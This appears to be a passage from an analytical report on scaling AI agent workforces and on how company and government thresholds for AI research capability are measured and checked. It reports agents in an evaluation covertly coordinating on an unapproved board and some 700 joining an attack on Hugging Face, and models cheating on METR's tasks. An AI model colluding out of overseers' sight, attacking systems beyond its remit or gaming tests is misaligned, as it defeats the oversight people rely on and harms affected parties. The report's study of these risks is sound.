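The fixed budget fits a company that has a fixed stock of chips and must choose between one agent and several. It doesn't show what happens when a company buys more chips and adds agents without taking computing away from the others. The tasks were also small, averaging about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, and a curve fitted to teams of at most four agents is not a reliable guide to teams of a million. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) adds some support for the general pattern, finding that efficiency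 changes non-linearly as agents are added and that structured coordination can keep the overhead down. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

### From two hours to eleven days

In 2024 METR's RE-Bench gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning engineering tasks and time limits. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents' speed gave them an early lead, but they gained much less from extra time. A company that converted the two-hour result into a number of workers would overestimate what the agents could do in a week.

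Newer models make better use of long budgets. GPT-6 Astra spent 84 hours on one of its proofs of an open conjecture. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes an even longer project. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account is not independent. But Willison (2026) confirmed that the Rust version had reached users when he found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

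Sumner divided the work into about 50 workflows and ran up to four at once, with 16 copies in each. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote or fixed code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and that the tokens cost about $165,000.

If a year is 2,000 working hours, the three engineers would have worked 6,000 hours, and the AI cost about $27.50 per hour of their work. The model wrote 690 million tokens, or about 115,000 per hour of human work, which is near the bottom of the range GPT-5 used on METR's tasks. Sixty-four copies running for 11 days would amount to about 16,900 hours, so each copy would have done about a third as much work per hour as a person. The true figure is higher, because 64 was the peak number of copies, but probably well short of ten times a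 person's work per hour.

The number of tokens also suggests that the copies often waited. If all 64 copies ran for the full 11 days, 690 million tokens is about 11 tokens a second each, roughly a quarter of the speed Epoch AI measured for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Either far fewer than 64 copies were usually running, or this model was slower, or the copies spent much of their time waiting for programs and disks. Sumner reports that a single slow search command could freeze the machine's disk for minutes.

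Writing the code took less time than the work that followed. Less than two days after the first translated code arrived, the copies had moved on to about 16,000 compiler errors, and Sumner merged the new version eight days later. The first attempt to run many copies at once had failed within minutes because copies sharing one set of files undid one another's unsaved work. Sumner then banned the commands that caused this and gave each group of 16 copies its own set of files.

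Translating code is unusually well suited to many copies. Sumner could divide the work by file and then by error, and Bun already had tests with more than a million checks that worked in either language. The tests didn't catch everything, and the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. The three engineers would never have done the work themselves. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep the old code and keep fixing its bugs one at a time.

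Even so, the port is evidence that copies do not always scale badly. A company would need about 95 engineers working forty-hour weeks to put in 6,000 hours over the same 11 days. That many people could hardly have learned the code and divided up the work in that time.

### From written code to released software

Bun is a single project with a very favourable set-up. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared what each did next.

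Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work unsupervised, produced far more code but released only a little more software:

| Measure | Change after adopting all the AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times as many |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times as many |
| Releases | 1.3 times as many |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much that work limits the gains. If the only change were that writing code became 17.3 times faster, a 30% rise in releases would mean that writing code had been about a quarter of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about 32%.

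In the economists' model, AI output can replace some human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code cannot replace any human effort at the next stage. At 0.25, if code and human effort counted equally in a stage, unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only about 26%. Companies can avoid this limit by automating the later stages too, and Demirer and colleagues found signs that newer agents already do some of that work.

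The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the economists examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may have been worse, or people may have needed time to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the study's matching may have missed differences between developers, and the data leave out most software that companies write for internal use. The study also counts releases but measures their quality only through ratings and downloads. Still, it shows that counting lines of code, which would make AI look like a huge new workforce, can exaggerate the extra software by more than a factor of ten. Counting commits exaggerates it about sixfold.

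### Agents that were supposed to work separately

In all of these cases, somebody had planned the agents' communication. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

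The number of agents mattered here because they could communicate. Copies with a shared board can pass on what they learn, so they repeat fewer of one another's failed attempts than isolated copies do, which raises the duplication exponent. The earlier formula for repeated attempts would not apply, because it assumes that attempts are independent. An evaluator who estimated the risk from one agent working alone would have missed this effect. METR's counts measure participation, not output, so we can't tell from them how much more 700 agents achieved than 70 would have.

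The supervisors' task also grew. Reading every message and file at 30 seconds each would take about 580 hours. But 700 of the 1,200 agents joined, so a random check of five agents would have included at least one of the 700 about 99% of the time. The check could have exposed the problem only if the supervisor had looked at the right moment and recognised what the agent was doing.

### Feedback in AI research

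The difference between number and speed matters most in AI research, where the copies' work could produce more or faster copies. Suppose researchers find a method that halves the computation each copy needs, so a company can run twice as many on the same chips. At a duplication exponent of 0.5, its research effort rises 1.41-fold. If the next halving needs 1.3 times as much research as the last, it takes less time and progress accelerates, but if it needs 1.6 times as much, it takes longer and the acceleration fades.

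If the company could instead use the whole saving to make each copy twice as fast, its research effort would double, and progress would accelerate even in the harder case. In practice, it could use only part of the saving to increase speed, because communication between chips limits how fast one copy can run. If the researchers are already waiting for experiments, neither more copies nor faster ones will help much.

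*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists, presents models of this loop. It defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as the point at which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The economists conclude that the loop might not lead to an intelligence explosion if ideas become harder to find or if people, compute or data become bottlenecks. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably lead to one. The economists add that higher output could pay for more compute and data, which would relieve some of these bottlenecks.

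Two of the nine work at METR. In a research note, METR (2026) describes the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the loop. The two researchers call the paper's numerical estimates a very loose first draft. They consider several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, compute and experiments, but find none of the evidence overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

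Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give bottlenecks less weight in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

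Under Amdahl's law, the limit on progress rises only as people's share of the work shrinks, however many copies the company runs, so the pace of automation matters a great deal. Demirer and colleagues measured a period in which people still did much of the later work, so their results can't show whether that share will keep shrinking. METR says AI companies could release many more facts that would help answer this, and the economists' paper lists the data they want.

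## Whether thresholds with stated limits can be measured and enforced

A company or government can enforce a limit on the speed, number or cost of AI systems only if it can tell when they exceed it. Designers of games and puzzles have tried similar limits on a small scale, giving an AI the same allowance as a person in one respect.

### Equal numbers of actions

In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had beaten two professional players by five games to nil each. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, the usual measure of a player's speed, while one of the professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, averaged about 390, so DeepMind could argue that the program had not won by being fast. Critics replied that the average was the wrong measure. During fights, AlphaStar's rate rose above 1,000 with hardly a wasted click, whereas many of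 a professional's clicks only repeat the previous one. The program could also see at once everything its units could see, while a person has to move a camera around the map. Komincz later beat a version that had to use the camera.

The version that DeepMind described in the journal *Nature* that October used the camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. The short window prevents a program from saving up actions for a fight. Under these rules AlphaStar still placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its actions were not quite equal to a human's, though, because one AlphaStar action could select units, give an order and choose a target, which the game's own counter records as up to three actions.

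The cap limited how fast one copy of AlphaStar could act, but not how accurately it clicked, how much computing it used or how long it had practised. Each agent in the January version had played for up to 200 years of game time. The cap also didn't limit how many games AlphaStar could play at once. This doesn't matter in a match, but the number of tasks a system can do at once would matter a great deal in an accounting firm.

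ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the coloured-grid puzzles on which o3 did well, limits total actions instead of their rate. Its puzzles are small games without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize compares the number of actions an AI needs with a human baseline and squares the ratio:

score on a level = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. This is a good measure of how efficiently a system learns from its surroundings, and it would suit some office work, such as accounting, where a client would notice having to answer 100 questions instead of ten. But the game waits for its player, so a system can reason for a second or an hour before each move, at a cost of a cent or $1,000, and get the same score.

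### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses human time as its scale. METR gathers tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then times skilled people on them or estimates how long they would need. It runs an AI several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

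Here h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 10 hours and b at 1, the model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person 2.5 hours and on 20% of tasks that take a person 40 hours.

The formula for a time horizon includes neither the model's running time nor its cost. A model that finishes ten-hour tasks in six minutes for $5 has the same horizon as one that finishes them in a month for $50,000. Ngo's t-AGI leaves the same two things unspecified, although METR measures time horizons on actual tasks. Ord had to gather prices separately to work out what an hour of agent work costs.

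By 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what the test could measure. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements with these tasks unreliable above 16 hours. If a model solved four of the five, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%, by the standard calculation used earlier for AISI's ten runs. Running the same five tasks again would reduce the noise in each result, but it would not make them a better sample of long projects.

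Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. METR estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. A third way of counting them gives 71 hours. If horizons double every four months, the difference between 11 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress. A rule that took effect at 40 hours, one working week, would apply to this model under the two higher estimates but not the lowest.

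More tasks would narrow the first kind of uncertainty, but somebody has to decide how to treat cheating, and that depends on the purpose of the test. An accounting firm should treat faked accounts as a failure. A safety team might worry more about a model that finds a way around the test than about one that does the work.

### The AI research thresholds in company policies

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each written thresholds for AI that does AI research, where copies could help to produce better copies.

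Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two levels, one of which is the automation level. A model reaches it if it can "fully automate the work of any team" at Google that is trying to make AI more capable, and if its "all-inclusive costs" are roughly the same as the team's. The cost condition is unusually firm because "all-inclusive" most naturally covers failed attempts and human checking as well as chips, so a company can't meet it by quoting a low price per token.

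The clause is vaguer about speed and number. It is unclear whether a system has automated a team's work if it charges what the team costs but takes three years to finish a one-year project. "Any team" could also mean each team taken separately or all of them at once. With 100 teams, the second reading requires about 100 times as much computing as the first.

A model reaches the framework's acceleration level once its use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". That condition sets no speed, number or cost, and gives no figure for "substantially".

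Two of the missing quantities come up elsewhere in the framework. Google DeepMind tries to test models with suitable inference compute, so its tests should detect a model that needs long reasoning to reach a level. When it decides whether safeguards are good enough, it may consider the scope of a deployment, since small private uses may pose much less risk than large public ones. The number of copies can therefore affect whether safeguards are judged good enough, but not whether a model is judged to have reached the level.

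The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two alternative tests. A model meets the first if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at costs "within a factor of 5". This test sets the number of human-equivalents at the size of the company's research staff and caps the cost.

The company in the earlier comparison of thresholds has 500 engineers and a compute budget of $1 million an hour. Software that runs around the clock needs 119 human-equivalents to do the work of 500 people on forty-hour weeks. If each expert costs $300 an hour, the AI may cost up to $1,500 an hour for each human-equivalent, or about $179,000 an hour in total. The company could meet the test by spending 18% of its compute budget on AI that does no more work than its present engineers. That would be extraordinary for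 the engineers, but AI progress might not speed up, and the lost compute could even slow it down.

The second test is whether AI is speeding up AI progress. It requires "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared with both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without them. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling.

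In Anthropic's worked example, training compute triples each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of this growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Unless the company also buys chips faster, compute still contributes only a factor of three, so algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year. If AI only doubled the pace of algorithmic work, effective compute would grow 27-fold, and progress would be one and a half times as fast.

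The wording has already caused confusion. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy updates page that readers could have taken an earlier version to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. In the April 2026 revision, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities, and the policy notes that doubling an input need not double the rate of progress. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap between code written and software released.

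The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two levels for self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it is a "superhuman research-scientist" agent, or if it causes an improvement the size of a model generation, such as that from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months.

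| Threshold | Speed of each copy | Number | Cost | Rate of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, automation | Open | Any one team, or possibly all | About the same as the team | Open |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Open | Open | Open | "Substantially" faster |
| Anthropic, substitution | Open | Enough to replace its research staff | Up to 5 times the staff's | Open |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Open | Open | Open | 2 times |
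| OpenAI, High | Open | One assistant's work per researcher | Open | Open |
| OpenAI, Critical (agent) | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| OpenAI, Critical (pace) | Open | Open | Open | 5 times that of 2024 |

None of the seven sets a speed for one copy, unlike the definitions of Greenblatt's TEDAI and the superhuman coder. The companies may not need to set one to judge research output, since many slow copies can sometimes replace a few fast ones. Speed matters more for supervising the copies.

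OpenAI's thresholds may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after GPT-6 Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed a new kind of limit, based on how well a model predicts text.

### Laws that count training compute

Governments have mostly based their thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January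 2025.

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against records of chips and running time. They can do this without agreeing on what a superhuman scientist is. But training compute is a fact about how a company made the model, and it doesn't measure how the company uses it.

Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 10^25 operations has about 290 billion parameters and needs about 6 × 10^11 operations per token. At the chip performance that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, one H100 could run about 40 copies at ten tokens a second. A company with 1,000 H100s could run about 40,000 copies of the model and one with a million could run about 40 million, but both would have the same duties under the training threshold.

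The American order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that threshold could run at most a million of the copies Karnofsky imagined, or 1,000 of the kind that cost $36 an hour. The order's drafters were thinking of clusters for training, but the government could also have used the reports to estimate how large an AI workforce a company could run. The EU law also lets the Commission consider how many users a model has, which is closer to a measure of scale than training compute is.

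Ord objects that a training threshold means less once developers improve models by running them for longer. By his rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 27 times as much inference performs about as well as one trained with 10^25, the European threshold. The threshold would miss the first model, but that model would probably be expensive to run at first, which would limit how many copies a company could afford. The European law deals better with inference used during a company's own training process, because its preamble counts computation used to generate synthetic training data.

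### A limit based on prediction

OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, records how well a model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for perplexity as a measure that developers could share. He wants them to agree on limits that nobody crosses until they have reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it alongside other evaluations. It does not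 suggest a value for the first limit.

The main advantage of perplexity as a measure is that it reflects better methods as well as more chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers it to compute because more efficient use of compute accounts for much of the acceleration in AI research.

Perplexity, like training compute, does not measure speed, number or cost. The accounting model has the same perplexity whether a firm runs one copy or a million. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity also misses longer reasoning, and Mint's *Explained* lists this among the weaknesses he names, along with the difficulty of comparing laboratories that use different data. He also notes that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, and that smaller reductions will bring larger jumps in ability as models approach it. A fixed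 step in perplexity would therefore allow more and more progress over time.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would hardly have captured that progress. Perplexity has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

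### Measuring progress instead of the system

Tests based on the rate of progress avoid several of these difficulties. A test of whether AI research has doubled in speed doesn't depend on whether a thousand fast copies or a million slow ones did the work, or on what they cost. Google DeepMind may use evidence about its own progress to judge whether a model has reached the company's thresholds. It argues that an outside group is unlikely to put much more effort into automating AI research than Google does, so the company's own experience is a fair guide to what the model can do.

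The drawback is delay. Suppose a company's effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, and progress then becomes twice as fast. After t years the company is ahead of the old trend by a factor of 9^t, which is 1.7 after three months and 3 after six. If its estimates of progress are uncertain by a factor of three, the doubling becomes clear only after six months, when the company has made a year's normal progress. OpenAI's condition is met only after a company has sustained five times the 2024 pace for three months, which amounts to 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace.

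Anthropic reduces the delay by counting a doubling that it "observes or expects". OpenAI does so by treating a superhuman research agent as sufficient, even without a change in pace. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds meant to be triggered before a model reaches a critical level. All three approaches require the judgements about capability that measuring the effect was supposed to avoid. Anthropic had trouble with such judgements before it adopted its present test. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its earlier threshold for automating entry-level research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like".

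A rate test can also remain unmet while the workforce grows several hundredfold. Aschenbrenner's guess about automated AI research implies that progress grows as about the sixth root of research effort. Meeting Anthropic's second test without extra chips requires algorithmic progress to triple, which would take 3^6, or 729, times as much research effort. A company with 500 researchers would need the equivalent of about 365,000.

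A higher exponent would reduce the number quickly, to only 4,500 at 0.5. But if Aschenbrenner is roughly right, a company could have hundreds of thousands of human-equivalents at work, far more than people could supervise closely, before the rate of progress doubled. Karnofsky worries about the number of copies and what they could do together, and that danger does not depend on how fast they improve AI. Anthropic's substitution test would catch this case much earlier, because it measures only whether the AI could replace the existing staff. A rate test is therefore a useful backstop, but a company that relied on it alone would find out late about some dangers and might miss others.

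### Who checks

The companies mostly decide for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI never defined what would make a research agent superhuman, even though models already outperform people at narrower tasks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the new version of the framework overall but finds that it still depends on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

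Anthropic promises an external review of its risk reports once it reaches its AI research threshold, but it does not promise to stop development at that point. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap whatever its competitors do. Anthropic addresses its stricter recommendations to the whole industry, arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Google DeepMind likewise says that its recommended security levels will have limited benefit unless the whole field adopts them.

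OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards, and it says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Shared limits would help only if companies could check one another's figures. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says that OpenAI's perplexity figures come from its internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

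The number of copies and their running time would be easier to check than perplexity or superhuman skill. A company has to schedule its copies on chips, so it can record how many ran, for how long and on what hardware. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to analyse them. An auditor could compare such logs with the company's chips and electricity use. A rule could require a new safety review whenever a company wanted to run more than a stated number of human-equivalents on its own research. The conversion to human-equivalents would remain disputed, but a rule could avoid it by stating the limit in chip-hours. Each chip-hour would produce more work as chips improved and models became more efficient, so the regulator would have to lower the limit regularly.

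Monitoring what the copies do is more expensive than counting them. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. That raises the cost of a human-equivalent hour from $10 to $12, so the earlier budget of $1 million an hour would buy a workforce of about 83,000 instead of 100,000. A company that skipped the monitoring could run a fifth more copies than a rival that paid for it, so each has a reason to want proof that the other is monitoring too.
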